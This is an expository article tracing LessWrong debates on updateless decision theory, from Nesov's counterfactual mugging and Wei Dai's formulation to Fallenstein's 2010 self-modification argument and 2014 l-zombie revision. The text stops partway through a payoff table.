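# Fallenstein's argument that self-modification justifies updateless decision theory

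## Counterfactual mugging and the case for ignoring evidence, 2009 to early 2010

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent picks the plan that is best according to its initial probabilities, and keeps to it even after evidence rules out some of the possibilities that made the plan attractive. The theory was developed in 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site for reasoning, decision theory and artificial intelligence. In April 2010 Benja Fallenstein, a member of the site, argued that the best reason to adopt UDT is that an agent able to rewrite its own decision procedure would choose to become updateless. Fallenstein was answering a post by Wei Dai, who had introduced the theory. Both posts drew on a puzzle about a coin toss that Vladimir Nesov had published a year earlier.

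An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before taking some piece of evidence into account. Updating means revising those probabilities on the evidence, so that possibilities the evidence rules out no longer count in a decision. For example, someone who gives a coin even chances and then sees tails stops planning for heads. A policy is a complete plan of what the agent will do for each thing it might observe. In most situations, it makes no difference whether an agent settles its whole policy in advance or updates as it goes and chooses one act at a time, but Nesov found a case where it does.

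### Omega's offer

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega, an imagined being that reliably predicts choices and always tells the truth, tells a person that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given the person $10,000, but only if they would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega can predict what the person would have done on tails even when the coin lands heads, so they could not get the $10,000 by falsely claiming that they would have paid.

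Before the toss, the two policies compare as follows:

- Pay on tails: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950
- Refuse on tails: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

After the coin has landed tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. The $10,000 belonged to a possibility that is now closed.

Nesov ruled out the easy justifications for paying. The player first learns of the offer after the toss, too late to sign a contract that would forfeit $1,000 to a third party for refusing Omega and so make paying the $100 cheaper. The offer is made only once, so a reputation for paying earns nothing later. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, but Nesov stipulated that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches. The player therefore cannot justify paying by pointing to copies who receive the money in other branches.

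According to LessWrong's wiki entry on counterfactual mugging, people generally agree that anyone who can precommit to paying should do so, but disagree about what to do without a precommitment. The two standard theories, causal and evidential decision theory, both recommend refusing. A causal decision theorist considers only what an act causes, and paying causes a loss. An evidential decision theorist treats an act as evidence about the world, but once the coin is known to be tails, paying isn't evidence of anything good. Yet before the toss, either theorist would see the value of agreeing to pay. LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* describes this as dynamic inconsistency and points out that it gives an AI system an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

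The replies under Nesov's post contain most of the arguments that later writers would make at greater length. One commenter imagined Omega apologising to someone because it would have paid them $10,000, but had simulated the other outcome of the coin toss and found that they refused to pay. Anyone hearing this would wish they had been the sort of person who pays, and the only way to be that sort of person is to pay when asked. A sceptic answered that this changes the case, because in Nesov's version the coin has already landed, the agent has lost, and there will be no further toss.

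A second commenter proposed an everyday version. A lottery has two tickets left at $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Several people thought you would owe Bob $100. But Bob is a friend whose future favours are worth having, and nothing in the story makes a win depend on your willingness to repay a loss. People may therefore think you should pay Bob for reasons that have little to do with the structure that makes Nesov's case hard.

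Another objection was that an agent has no more reason to train itself to please Omega than to please No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If the chance of meeting No-mega is p and the chance of meeting Omega is 1 − p, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better as long as p is below about 0.33. The value of each policy therefore depends on the agent's prior, which a defender of UDT can accept. But this calculation does not help someone who has met Omega, has no particular reason to expect No-mega, and still wants to keep the $100.

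### Dai's formulation

On 13 August 2009, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* set out a general procedure that implies paying. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and a data string, X, containing all its memories and sensory input. It must output a string, Y, which is its decision.

The agent first asks what would follow if S returned Y on input X rather than some other output Z. Some of the consequences are purely mathematical. Any program that calls S on X will receive Y. The choice also has consequences for programs that never call S but contain a different routine that logically must give the same answer. For example, if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent's code, or by reasoning correctly about it, the prediction will match the agent's output even though no signal passes between them.

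Dai then treats the physical universe as a program that calls S somewhere in its run. Since the agent does not know which program the universe is, it carries a list of all those it cares about, P1, P2, P3 and so on. Each program has an execution history, E1, E2, E3 and so on, and a utility function U scores the histories taken together. To decide, the agent goes through the possible outputs. For each Y it forms a probability distribution P_Y over the ways the programs might run if S returned Y on input X, and computes the expected utility:

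Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩)

It returns the output with the highest total.

The agent never removes a program from the list because of what it has observed. It uses the input X only to determine which calls to S its present choice governs. Often this makes no practical difference. If a program never calls S on X, and its run does not depend on the output in any other way, the agent can safely leave it out of the comparison.

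Dai gives an example to show that an updateless agent can still learn. An AI predicts the colours of balls drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white, and a logarithmic rule scores its predictions. The best policy, meaning the best function from past draws to predictions, gives red a probability of 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. A Bayesian would reach the same probabilities by updating, while the AI reaches them by looking for the best policy. The agent can therefore act differently on different observations, but it evaluates those actions across all the worlds on its list.

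In the mugging the two methods part. Dai writes the problem as a short program (with the sides of the coin swapped, so that Omega asks for money on heads) and starts the AI with a balance of $100. The AI receives the input "heads". If Omega predicts perfectly, the totals are:

- Return "give $100": ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,050
- Return anything else: ½ × $100 + ½ × $100 = $100

The difference is the same $4,950 that Nesov found. The AI pays even after learning that the coin fell heads, because the sum still includes the run of the program in which the coin fell tails, and that run depends on what S returns for "heads".

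Omega need not predict perfectly. With these stakes, paying is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point. The AI has to judge whether it does, and Dai assigns that judgement to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a stand-in for a theory of how to be uncertain about logical facts. Dai presented this as an open problem, so the 2009 proposal lacked an important part. The gap causes little trouble when the problem stipulates that Omega is reliable.

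*Timeline of Wei Dai publications* summarises a November 2009 post in which Dai discussed axioms by the economist Paolo Ghirardato. An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when the agent can be described as maximising expected utility and updating by Bayes's rule. Dai observed that one of the axioms fails in counterfactual mugging. This identifies an assumption that a defender of updating needs, but it does not show that paying is right, since the defender can keep the axiom and refuse to pay Omega. In a February 2010 post, Dai corrected UDT after finding a case in which the original procedure, which chose an output only for the input actually received, seemed to miss the best overall plan. The revised agent still pays Omega, as the original did, but it chooses its whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once, and later accounts of UDT call this mapping a "policy".

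### Yudkowsky's endorsement and its price

Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, had been developing a rival theory that he called timeless decision theory. He had no general account of counterfactual mugging, and in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) he acknowledged that Nesov and Dai might have solved a problem his own theory left open. In a comment to Dai, he wrote that there might be an argument that forces us to accept the updateless theory. Paying is reflectively consistent for an agent that expects to face counterfactual muggings, meaning that an agent that pays would not choose to replace its decision theory. Dai had found a simple algorithm that produces this behaviour, and Yudkowsky wrote that unless someone could find a simpler one, "we may have to accept it". Dai replied that Nesov deserved the credit for the solution and that he had only restated it more clearly.

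Yudkowsky called the theory, taken at face value, "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards". In his example, someone flips a coin. On tails, you wake in a red room. On heads, the experimenter creates one copy of you in a red room and a googolplex (a vast number) of copies in green rooms. Suppose you wake and see red. If you think of yourself as a random pick from the copies that exist, then seeing red is certain on tails and almost impossible on heads, so you should be all but sure of tails. An updateless agent instead behaves as though the chance of tails were still 50%, because on either result exactly one copy sees red and acts on it.

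Adopting the Self-Indication Assumption, which favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they contain, restores the 50%. It gives heads extra weight, which cancels the low probability of being the one copy in the red room. Yudkowsky thought that accepting UDT meant either accepting this assumption or giving up anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from one's own existence and position. He could not yet say what beliefs the agent's behaviour corresponded to.

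His argument from consistency assumes that the agent *expects* to face such muggings. It applies to anyone looking ahead to tosses whose results are unknown. It is less clear that it applies to someone who first hears of the bet after losing it, as in the case Nesov described.

### The Great Filter

Dai soon applied the theory to a bet of that kind, with the survival of humanity as the stake. The bet involves the Great Filter, an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* explains that the universe holds a vast amount of matter, yet we observe no expanding, lasting life in it. Something must stop nearly all matter from getting that far. The obstacle may lie behind us, if life hardly ever begins, for instance, or ahead of us, if civilisations like ours nearly always perish. The philosopher Nick Bostrom hoped that probes would find Mars sterile because, as Centauri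 Dreams (2013) reports his reasoning, finding that life is common would rule out a leading candidate for an early filter and make a late one more likely.

Dai's *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, posted on 4 April 2010, disputes the hope. It imagines that Omega will toss a fair coin and wipe out humanity on heads, either one minute from now or in five years. Omega picks the date now by predicting which one you would choose one day before the five years are up. Today you should want the late date, which gives everyone five more years if the coin lands heads and makes no difference if it lands tails. Your later self may be tempted to choose the early date, reasoning that an early toss must have landed tails because you survived, whereas a late toss would happen tomorrow. Dai regards giving in to this temptation as a plain case of inconsistency over time.

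In the second scenario, the early date has already passed. A million years ago, Omega hid a doomsday device in the solar system, predicted whether you would press a certain button today, and tossed a coin.

| | Tails | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Omega predicted that you would press | Nothing happens | The device destroys Earth just after you press |
| Omega predicted that you would not press | Nothing happens | The device destroyed Earth a million years ago |

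Let V be the value of the last million years of history and F the value of the future. Under the prior, a policy of pressing is worth V + ½F, and a policy of not pressing is worth ½V + ½F. Pressing is better by ½V, provided that history so far has been worth having, which Dai explicitly assumes. Updating on the fact that Earth is still here reverses this ranking. If you don't press the button, and Omega predicted that, the coin must have landed tails and the future is safe. Not pressing then seems to be worth V + F, compared with V + ½F for pressing. Dai holds that the problem has the same structure as the choice about timing and that the right decision is to press, despite a 50% chance of destroying the world immediately.

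Dai inferred from this that a late filter is not worse news than an early one. If we would be right to choose a late filter, we have no reason to be sorry when we learn that we have one. A universe with a late filter contains somewhat more life. Dai blamed the feeling that a late filter is worse news on subjective anticipation, our habit of asking what we ourselves are about to experience. He still agreed with Hanson that work against late filters could be justified. Such work wastes resources in universes without late filters, but it helps the universes that have them, where copies of us are more common.

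The step from choices to news was the weakest part of the post. One commenter preferred a late toss to an early one, but most preferred an early toss already known to have landed tails. Another proposed that news is bad when it lowers expected utility given everything we already know, including that we have got this far. By that definition, a late filter is bad news even for someone who would press the button. Dai conceded that his claim might reflect confusion about the purpose of calling something "bad news".

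The concession left the argument about the button intact, but a commenter objected to that argument on different grounds. The commenter granted that late filters are good from a "God-view", but did not see why a commitment one might have wanted to make before the universe began should matter to someone who already knows how things turned out. The reply in the thread was that UDT is meant to give the best decision at any time without precommitment, and that the view from before the beginning of time is correct whatever one has since learned. A week after Dai's post, Fallenstein accepted updatelessness but rejected that reason for it.

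## The argument of April 2010

Fallenstein posted a reply to *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* on LessWrong on 11 April 2010. The reply keeps Dai's button and doomsday device, but you now build an AI, and Omega makes its offer to the AI instead of to you. Omega also calculates a distant digit of pi instead of tossing a coin, as it did in Dai's version.

### The button and the digit

Omega tells the AI that it calculated this digit a million years ago. The digit lies so far along that the AI cannot calculate it in the time it has. If the digit was odd, Omega built a device that will destroy the solar system if the AI presses the button. If the digit was even, Omega predicted whether the AI would press the button, and immediately destroyed Earth if it predicted that the AI would not. Omega predicted this without simulating the AI's human creator as a conscious being.

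Fallenstein wanted the creator to be able to infer from their own existence that Omega did not destroy Earth, and therefore that the digit is odd. A reader with the username FAWS pointed out that the creator's existence rules out only one of the four combinations of digit and choice, the one in which the digit is even and the AI would not press. If the digit is even and the AI would press, Earth survives and the creator still exists. The creator can therefore conclude only that if the AI will not press, the digit is odd. FAWS complained that a creator who then makes sure that the AI won't press is treating a digit of pi as something one can choose. Fallenstein denied having meant that, since calculating pi does not involve calculating what the AI will do, but granted that the formulation had "a serious bug".

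Fallenstein repaired the case by adding a visible sign. If the digit is even and Omega predicts that the AI will press, Omega spares Earth but turns the star Alpha Centauri purple. A creator who is alive and sees no purple star can now rule out both even cases.

Suppose humanity's long-term survival is worth 1,000, a further million years followed by destruction is worth 10, and destruction a million years ago is worth 0.

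| | Digit even | Digit odd |
|---|---|---|
| AI presses | Earth survives under a purple Alpha Centauri (1,000) | Earth lasts a million years, then the device destroys it (10) |
| AI does not press | Omega destroyed Earth a million years ago (0) | Earth survives (1,000) |

Someone who has no idea whether the digit is even or odd would compare the two policies like this:

- Press: ½ × 1,000 + ½ × 10 = 505
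- Do not press: ½ × 0 + ½ × 1,000 = 500

Pressing is better by 5, half the value of the extra million years. Once you know that the digit is odd, only the right-hand column matters, where pressing scores 10 and not pressing scores 1,000. With these values, very little evidence is enough to reverse the ranking, because pressing is the better policy only if the probability of an even digit is above about 49.7%.

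Dai later wrote the problem as a short program, which makes explicit what Omega predicts. The AI's input includes the statement that Alpha Centauri does not look purple, and Omega predicts how the AI would respond to that input. If the digit is even and the AI would press, the star is purple and the AI never receives the input. How it would have responded still matters, because that is why Earth survived.

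The repair made the case harsher than Dai's. In Dai's version, someone who presses the button has a 50% chance of surviving, because they have no evidence of how the coin landed. In Fallenstein's, the creator of an AI that presses the button knows that humanity will be destroyed. Fallenstein could not immediately think of a repair that kept the scenario obviously analogous to Dai's, but thought the argument was unaffected. FAWS observed that if the creator knows the digit is odd whatever the AI does, the problem reduces to a counterfactual mugging with very high stakes. Fallenstein agreed, and thought Dai had had the same structure in mind.

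### Why a digit of pi

Although it is natural to say that a coin that landed tails could have landed heads, a digit of pi could not have been different. If the digit is odd, the world in which it is even is logically impossible, and an AI that presses the button "wins big in a certain logically impossible world" while destroying the real one.

Fallenstein then asked whether the AI should press if Omega had used the *first* digit of pi. That digit is 3, and hardly anyone would want an AI to sacrifice humanity for a world in which it is even. Fallenstein inferred that even a follower of UDT should probably not start from a prior that gives significant weight to logical propositions they know to be false.

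A commenter replied that the example does not show this. An AI can calculate the first digit of pi, so its creator need not write the answer into its prior. In a harder version, Omega would reveal that it had picked some proposition to which it gave a 50% chance of being true, but not which one. Fallenstein asked whether there might be a logical fact that the creator knows but the AI could not easily work out. The commenter thought not, because a properly designed AI should be able to figure out any logical fact its designer knows. Fallenstein suggested that an astronomical observation might somehow reveal digits of Chaitin's constant, a number that no program can fully compute and whose digits encode which computer programs eventually halt, but conceded that this was much subtler than the original point.

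The Alpha Centauri case is more convincing than the first-digit case. The creator learns the digit by looking at the sky, not by calculating it. An AI that can see the same sky could draw the same conclusion, but an updateless AI whose prior dates from before the observation will press anyway.

The dilemma exists only if the AI cannot calculate the digit. Another commenter joked that the AI should calculate it and press only if it is even. An AI that could do this would score 1,000 in both columns of the table.

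Ignorance about mathematics can justify a commitment just as ignorance about a coin can. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, another LessWrong post, concerns a mugging based on the millionth digit of pi. The agent has to choose its decision algorithm before it has enough computing power to find the digit. If it currently gives even and odd equal chances, it probably wants an algorithm that will pay up later, even when faced with a proof that it has lost the bet. Fallenstein's argument allows for this, because it depends on whether the agent knew the digit when it chose the algorithm.

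### Dating the prior to the moment of change

The post calls an agent that keeps to its earlier plan a "timeless decider", which here means the same as an updateless agent. Fallenstein's argument for becoming one has three steps:

1. An agent that can rewrite its own source code, and that might meet Omega in the future, maximises its expected utility by rewriting itself as a timeless decider. In Nesov's original problem, an agent that does this before it learns how the coin landed gains $4,950 in expectation.
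2. The agent makes this calculation with the probabilities it has *now*. If it has already ruled out a possibility, doing better in that possibility adds nothing to the total, and gives it no reason to change.
3. The prior that the rewritten agent keeps to should therefore be the one it had at the moment of change, including everything it knew by then. The argument gives it no reason to go back to the probabilities of some earlier time, let alone those of the big bang.

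In symbols, let t be the moment of change, P_t(w) the probability that the agent gives at t to a possible world w, and U(π, w) the utility of following policy π in that world. The rewritten agent follows the policy that maximises

Σ P_t(w) × U(π, w)

An agent that aims at reflective consistency from the beginning of the universe does the same sum with P_0, the probabilities from before any observation at all. The two agents agree unless something learned between the beginning and t changes which policy is best. In the Alpha Centauri case, something does:

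| When the creator fixes the AI's prior | Probability that the digit is even | Press | Do not press | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence about the digit | ½ | 505 | 500 | Presses |
| After seeing that Earth exists and the star is not purple | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | Does not press |

Fallenstein accepted that someone who built the AI two million years ago should have built one that presses, but that someone who builds it today should not.

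In ordinary counterfactual muggings, this means that an agent should program itself, or its AI, to pay in any mugging it does not yet know it has lost, but not in those it already knew it had lost when it decided to become a timeless decider. The time of the coin toss matters only if it affects what the agent knew when it made that decision. Suppose an agent rewrites itself on Monday, and on Wednesday Omega asks it for $100 because a coin landed tails the previous Friday. If the agent first hears of the coin on Wednesday, it pays, because on Monday it still gave heads a 50% chance. If it has known since Saturday that the coin landed tails, it keeps the money.

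This partly answers the worry about someone who first hears of a bet after losing it. If they became updateless before hearing of the bet, they have a reason to pay. If they did not, Fallenstein's argument gives them no reason to pay now, but it does give them a reason to become the kind of agent that pays next time.

Once the agent has fixed its prior, it must not choose a new one whenever that would be convenient, because an agent that could keep doing so would be an agent that updates. Fallenstein pointed out that you don't want to be able to choose a new prior tomorrow, just after Omega has appeared with bad news. By your best reasoning today, there is a 50% chance that this freedom will cost you the prize, a million dollars in Fallenstein's example.

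One commenter asked why the creator should treat pressing as a losing decision while the AI should not, and whether one decision theory was ideal for people and another for AIs. Fallenstein answered that the AI should know that pressing is a losing decision and be able to conclude that it will certainly wipe out humanity. A creator who does not yet know the digit should still program the AI to press, because only an AI that would knowingly destroy humanity in one possible future can save humanity in the other. Fallenstein added that the sensible question is what humans should do, including how they should build their AIs, and that there is no separate question of how an AI should act. Fallenstein also said that a human might listen to advice, but a well-designed AI probably should not.

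On this answer, the justification lies in the decision to build or rewrite the agent. When the AI later faces the button, it acts as the best available design would have it act, even if another act would be better given what it knows.

An awkward consequence of the view is that the date of the change is arbitrary. Two agents with the same values and observations can respond differently to the same offer because one became updateless a week before the other. Fallenstein admitted that this kind of justification was perhaps less elegant than consistency "all the way from the big bang on", but said its advantage was that "in the worlds we can't rule out yet, it's more likely to win".

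Later writers on LessWrong described the same kind of commitment in more general terms. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes an agent that starts with some decision theory X that updates, such as evidential decision theory. The agent cannot foresee every problem it will face, so it makes a single general commitment to act as it would have wanted to commit to acting, had it known about the problem in advance. It then becomes "Son of X". What it has committed to depends on what X would have endorsed at the time of the change, as in Fallenstein's third step. A commenter on *in defense of anthropically updating edt* mentioned becoming updateless with respect to one's prior at the time of modification as one of several options, and was unsure which to choose.

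People cannot rewrite their source code, and Fallenstein recommended only that they make themselves into timeless deciders if they can. One commenter suggested that an agent without perfect self-control could strengthen its commitments gradually, because even a commitment that might fail is better than none. For instance, if the agent has a 10% chance of paying and Omega rewards it with the same probability, the policy is worth $495 before the toss, a tenth of the value of paying for certain. The commenter wrote that the agent can affect predictions of its future decisions, even though it can't stop Omega from having predicted a bad decision it would have made a year ago.

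### Dai's question about building the AI

Dai later asked in reply how we would build an AI that would not press the button, supposing Fallenstein is right and we do want one.

Dai considered three methods. The creator might give the AI "this digit is odd" as an axiom, but the creator does not yet know, when writing the program, that Omega will make this offer. The creator might instead tell the AI that they are conscious and have seen that Alpha Centauri is not purple. That fails because Omega would have predicted the AI's output given those same words. The third method, which Dai thought would work, is to give the AI a utility function that places no intrinsic value on beings in a universe with a purple Alpha Centauri. The top-left cell of the table then falls from 1,000 to 0. Pressing scores ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 and not pressing still scores 500, so the AI does not press the button.

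Fallenstein preferred to change what the AI believes. Assuming for the example that we know the universe's source code, Fallenstein proposed having UDT's "mathematical intuition" module assign a low probability to the proposition that the code would produce a purple Alpha Centauri. In a simplified version that uses logic instead of probabilities, the creator tells the AI that the universe does not contain a purple Alpha Centauri, and the AI concludes that the digit is odd.

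That conclusion also requires the AI to take it as given that Earth survived. Without a purple star, the digit could still be an even number if the AI would not press and Omega has already destroyed Earth. But the proposal gives the right result without this premise. If there is no purple star and the AI presses, the digit must be odd, so pressing scores 10, while not pressing scores at least 500.

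Each method has a drawback. An AI built by Dai's method would place no intrinsic value on people under a purple Alpha Centauri, whatever had turned the star purple. Fallenstein's method doesn't change the AI's values, but it depends on the module that Dai had left as an open problem. Fallenstein called the proposal "a little fuzzy" and said it was not obvious what it would mean to tell the module that a single proposition, rather than a complete theory, was improbable.

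In the same reply, Fallenstein was no longer sure that the post's reasoning was correct, though it still seemed right. The best action given yesterday's information can differ from the best action given today's. Acting inconsistently over time is bad, so you should become a timeless decider, but that does not make paying Omega ideal given what you know today. Choosing by yesterday's knowledge is only the best of the bad alternatives. Fallenstein did not think the same was true of choosing by what some counterfactual version of you would have known a million years ago.

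### Armstrong's question and the one-dollar fee

Stuart Armstrong, another contributor to LessWrong, pointed out that the "you" who builds the AI could also be a UDT agent, which raised the question of whether the example set UDT against itself.

Fallenstein answered that the disagreement is between UDT applied to the information available before a bet is settled and UDT applied to the information available afterwards. UDT does not always make the choice that is best given the information available at the time. Fallenstein did not regard this as a defect, because an agent that always made that choice would be inconsistent over time and would get a bad payoff.

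To show this, Fallenstein added an entry fee to the counterfactual mugging. You must pay $1 before the toss, and another $100 if the coin lands tails, in order to win $10,000 if it lands heads. Omega can predict whether you would make the second payment. The possible policies compare as follows:

- Pay the $1, and pay the $100 on tails: −$1 + ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,949
- Pay the $1, but refuse to pay on tails: −$1
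- Do not enter: $0

Before the toss, the best plan is to pay the $1 fee, and then pay again if the coin lands tails, but once it has landed tails, the best act is to refuse. An agent that follows both judgements pays the fee every time and never wins, because Omega foresees that it will refuse. Fallenstein called such an agent a money pump.

An agent that updates will keep its dollar if it foresees its own refusal, because it will see that the fee buys nothing. But its expected payoff is still $4,949 lower than the consistent payer's, so it would have good reason to rewrite itself before the toss if it could.

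Another commenter, who agreed with Fallenstein, argued from how agents are designed. If you find yourself declining to pay Omega, you can infer that your designer was either foolish, and failed to give you the policy with the highest expected utility, or well informed, and predicted the coin confidently enough to design you for the result that actually occurred. Humans already know that the first explanation applies to them, since natural selection did not take Omega into account. Finding that you refuse is therefore not even bad news, because it probably means that a poor designer got lucky. The commenter still thought that you ought to do better than your designer by modifying yourself and any progeny to act more in accordance with UDT in the future.

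## The objection from unrealised people, and Fallenstein's change of mind in 2014

The creator in Fallenstein's example reasons that they exist, so Omega did not destroy Earth. One commenter in the 2010 thread objected that Omega's model of the creator would reach the same conclusion. Nothing in a decision process directly shows whether anything real or conscious is carrying it out. Another comment put the objection in terms of probability. An accurate prediction method has to predict what the AI would do if a conscious human had built it, so the belief that a conscious human built the AI is equally strong whether or not Earth survived. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1:1, and the belief does not change the probability that Earth survived.

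### FAWS's comparison with transparent boxes

FAWS compared the case with the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. In the original problem, Omega offers you two boxes. One contains a small prize, and the other contains a large one only if Omega predicted that you would take that box alone. In the transparent version, you can see what is inside before you choose. People disposed to take both boxes hardly ever find both full, even though taking both looks safe when they are. FAWS suspected that Fallenstein would take both if Omega said that it used no conscious simulations, and thought this would be a mistake, because "consciousness doesn't have magic powers either".

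Fallenstein was unsure about the transparent boxes, but thought that someone who expects to take both and then sees both full should be very confused, because one of their assumptions must be false. Fallenstein compared this to Omega mentioning in passing that six times nine is forty-two. Fallenstein then offered a simpler case in which Omega predicts nothing, but tossed a coin a million years ago and would have destroyed the solar system if it had landed heads. Fallenstein suggested that your existence now surely shows that the coin landed tails.

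FAWS agreed, because nobody's choice affects the result in that case, and replied with a case where a choice does. Omega, which is never wrong, tells you it has predicted that you will give it $100. If it had predicted a refusal, it would have given you $100 instead. You should refuse, even though refusing seems to contradict what Omega has just told you. Someone who pays because they reason that Omega is never wrong is the sort of person who loses $100. To get the money, you have to be someone who would refuse, and then Omega will never tell you it has predicted that you will pay. FAWS concluded that you must not treat your own situation as more real than the hypothetical one, because the hypothetical person has to give the same answer.

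Fallenstein replied that a prediction need not be a conscious simulation. A calculation too coarse to simulate a brain might still predict very well what the brain will do, much as people predict one another. A commenter objected that for any such shortcut, someone could build a mind that always proves it wrong, so a thought experiment that needs a perfect predictor cannot also rule out simulation. But Dai's calculation for the mugging had shown that these problems do not need a perfect predictor. Fallenstein's reply still leaves the 1:1 ratio in place, because even an unconscious prediction is a prediction of what someone who believes they exist would do.

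Fallenstein also applied the post's rule about already known facts to existence. If you would not exist as a conscious being had a calculation come out differently, its result belongs to your "logical past". Fallenstein could not rigorously justify a difference between a brain that is simulated and one that is not, but wanted to act well in case there is one. Fallenstein asked why, if there is no difference, anyone should care whether Omega "really" destroyed Earth, since life would go on seeming the same.

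### L-zombies and the 1/1,000 coin

In early 2014 Fallenstein named the commenters' hypothetical people "l-zombies", or "logical philosophical zombies". An l-zombie is a mathematically possible person who is never physically realised and so is not conscious. We can think of one as a computer program that nobody ever runs, but that would reproduce a person's thoughts if someone did. It would then say that it was conscious.

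Fallenstein doubted that there are any l-zombies, because the universe is probably infinite, in which case every possible human brain exists somewhere. But the evidence for this was not overwhelming, and Fallenstein thought the concept was useful for reasoning about worlds in which some people exist to a greater degree than others.

Suppose l-zombies do exist. In a universe of modest size, nearly all possible human experiences go unrealised, so if you can't infer anything from being conscious, you should conclude that you are almost certainly an l-zombie. Fallenstein would not accept this conclusion. If everyone infers from their experiences that they exist, the l-zombies will be wrong, but everyone who consciously makes this inference will be right. The l-zombies' mistakes usually do no harm, since their decisions don't affect the real world.

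A counterfactual mugging is an exception. In Fallenstein's new example, Omega tosses a coin that has a 1/1,000 chance of landing heads. It lands heads, and Omega asks you to choose between a friendly AI, which would secure humanity's future, and the destruction of humanity. Before the toss, Omega predicted what you would choose on heads, and it would have acted on this prediction if the coin had landed tails.

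| Your choice if the coin lands heads | Heads (1/1,000) | Tails (999/1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | Humanity is saved | Omega destroys humanity |
| Destruction | Omega destroys humanity | Humanity is saved |

A policy of choosing destruction saves humanity with probability 999/1,000, and a policy of choosing the friendly AI saves it with probability 1/1,000. If you expect to face this offer, you should want to become someone who chooses destruction. If you instead update on hearing that the coin landed heads, the friendly AI looks obviously better.

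When the coin lands tails, Omega never tells anyone that it landed heads, so the version of you who hears those words is an l-zombie. Humanity's survival depends on how that l-zombie would answer. Fallenstein had defended updating on the ground that l-zombies' mistakes are harmless, but in this case they are not. The decision process is the same mathematical object in both worlds, so it has no evidence about which world is real. Fallenstein thus conceded the point that the commenters had made in 2010.

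Fallenstein now also accepted destruction as the answer most likely to be correct in the Alpha Centauri case, where Omega tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned the star purple on tails. The 2010 argument gave nobody a motive to choose destruction here. But if the coin had landed tails, there would still be possible people who had never seen a purple star. They would reason exactly as we do, and Omega would act on their answer.

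Some readers of the 2014 post objected that the idea undermined itself, because an l-zombie has to be run before it can do anything, and then it is no longer an l-zombie. One reader argued that working out every step of a program is the same as running it. Another replied that Omega need not go that far. Someone who has seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200 can guess that it will turn 10,000 into 20,000 without running it. Critics also said that no program is ever wrong in thinking "I am conscious", because a program that nobody runs thinks nothing. That may be a good reason to avoid the phrase "l-zombies are wrong", but the argument about the coin requires only that there is a fact about what you would choose and that Omega can find it out. If Omega can find it out only by running you, then the person who hears "heads" in the tails world is conscious after all, and you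 have even less reason to assume you are not that person.

Fallenstein made a similar point in *SUDT* (2014), which presents a simplified form of updateless decision theory. If every possible person is real to some degree, the version of you who hears "heads" also exists in the tails world, and the argument is stronger.

*SUDT* also applies the argument to a problem by LessWrong member Psy-Kosh, in which Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses the same coin. On heads it asks all of them to name a side, and on tails it asks one person picked at random. Humanity survives if everyone who is asked names the side that came up. For someone who is asked, heads is about 1,000 times as likely as tails, so naming heads seems best. But if everyone reasons this way, humanity survives with probability 1/1,000, compared with 999/1,000 if everyone names tails.

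A commenter, discussing a variant with a million copies of one person, denied that updating recommends heads. The commenter argued that when the coin lands heads, each copy makes only a millionth of the decision and should count only that part. This divides the weight of heads by a million, which far more than offsets the 1,000 to 1 odds, so updating favours tails. The example therefore counts against updating only if each person treats the whole decision as their own.

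### Why a late filter is still bad news

Fallenstein now agreed with Dai that, given a choice between destroying the world today and having had Omega destroy it a million years ago, you should destroy it today. But Fallenstein still rejected Dai's conclusion that a late Great Filter is good news.

The reason is clearest with the 1/1,000 coin. Suppose you choose destruction, which by your prior almost certainly saves humanity, and you feel cheerful about it. If the coin landed heads, you are conscious and feel cheerful just before humanity dies. If it landed tails, humanity is saved, but you are an l-zombie and feel nothing. The only cheerfulness anyone experiences is therefore mistaken. Fallenstein recommended choosing destruction and being "deeply sad about it". The same response suits news of a late filter, since the people who actually hear it are the ones in danger.

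This separates what you should believe from how you should choose. Fallenstein expected a correctly designed AI to decide by updateless reasoning and to use updated probabilities only in intermediate calculations. A person might still want to know what the world is probably like, even if they don't use that knowledge to make decisions. On Fallenstein's account, calling news "bad" describes the situation of the people who receive it.

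### A button that saves nobody

L-zombies were only part of the reason for the retraction. In a post on 28 February 2014, Fallenstein wrote that updating at least looks sensible in the counterfactual mugging, and described a problem where it does not.

Omega put you into suspension in 2014 and wakes you in 2100. It hands you a box with a button, and pressing it will leave you worse off. (Fallenstein originally made the penalty torture, but apologised after a reader complained and agreed that losing $1 would have served as well.) Omega explains that either humanity is flourishing and Omega predicted that you would press the button, or humanity has wiped itself out and Omega predicted that you would not. In any other case, Omega would have woken you without giving you the button.

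Pressing the button does not affect whether humanity survived. It leaves you worse off, and a policy of pressing changes the circumstances in which Omega hands you the button. You should therefore not press it.

To compare decision rules, suppose that a flourishing humanity is worth 1,000, extinction is worth 0, and pressing costs 1. The two futures are equally likely, and Omega mispredicts you 1% of the time. There are then four possible worlds:

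| World | Prior probability | Policy: press | Policy: do not press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity flourishes, Omega predicts correctly | 49.5% | Button, 999 | No button, 1,000 |
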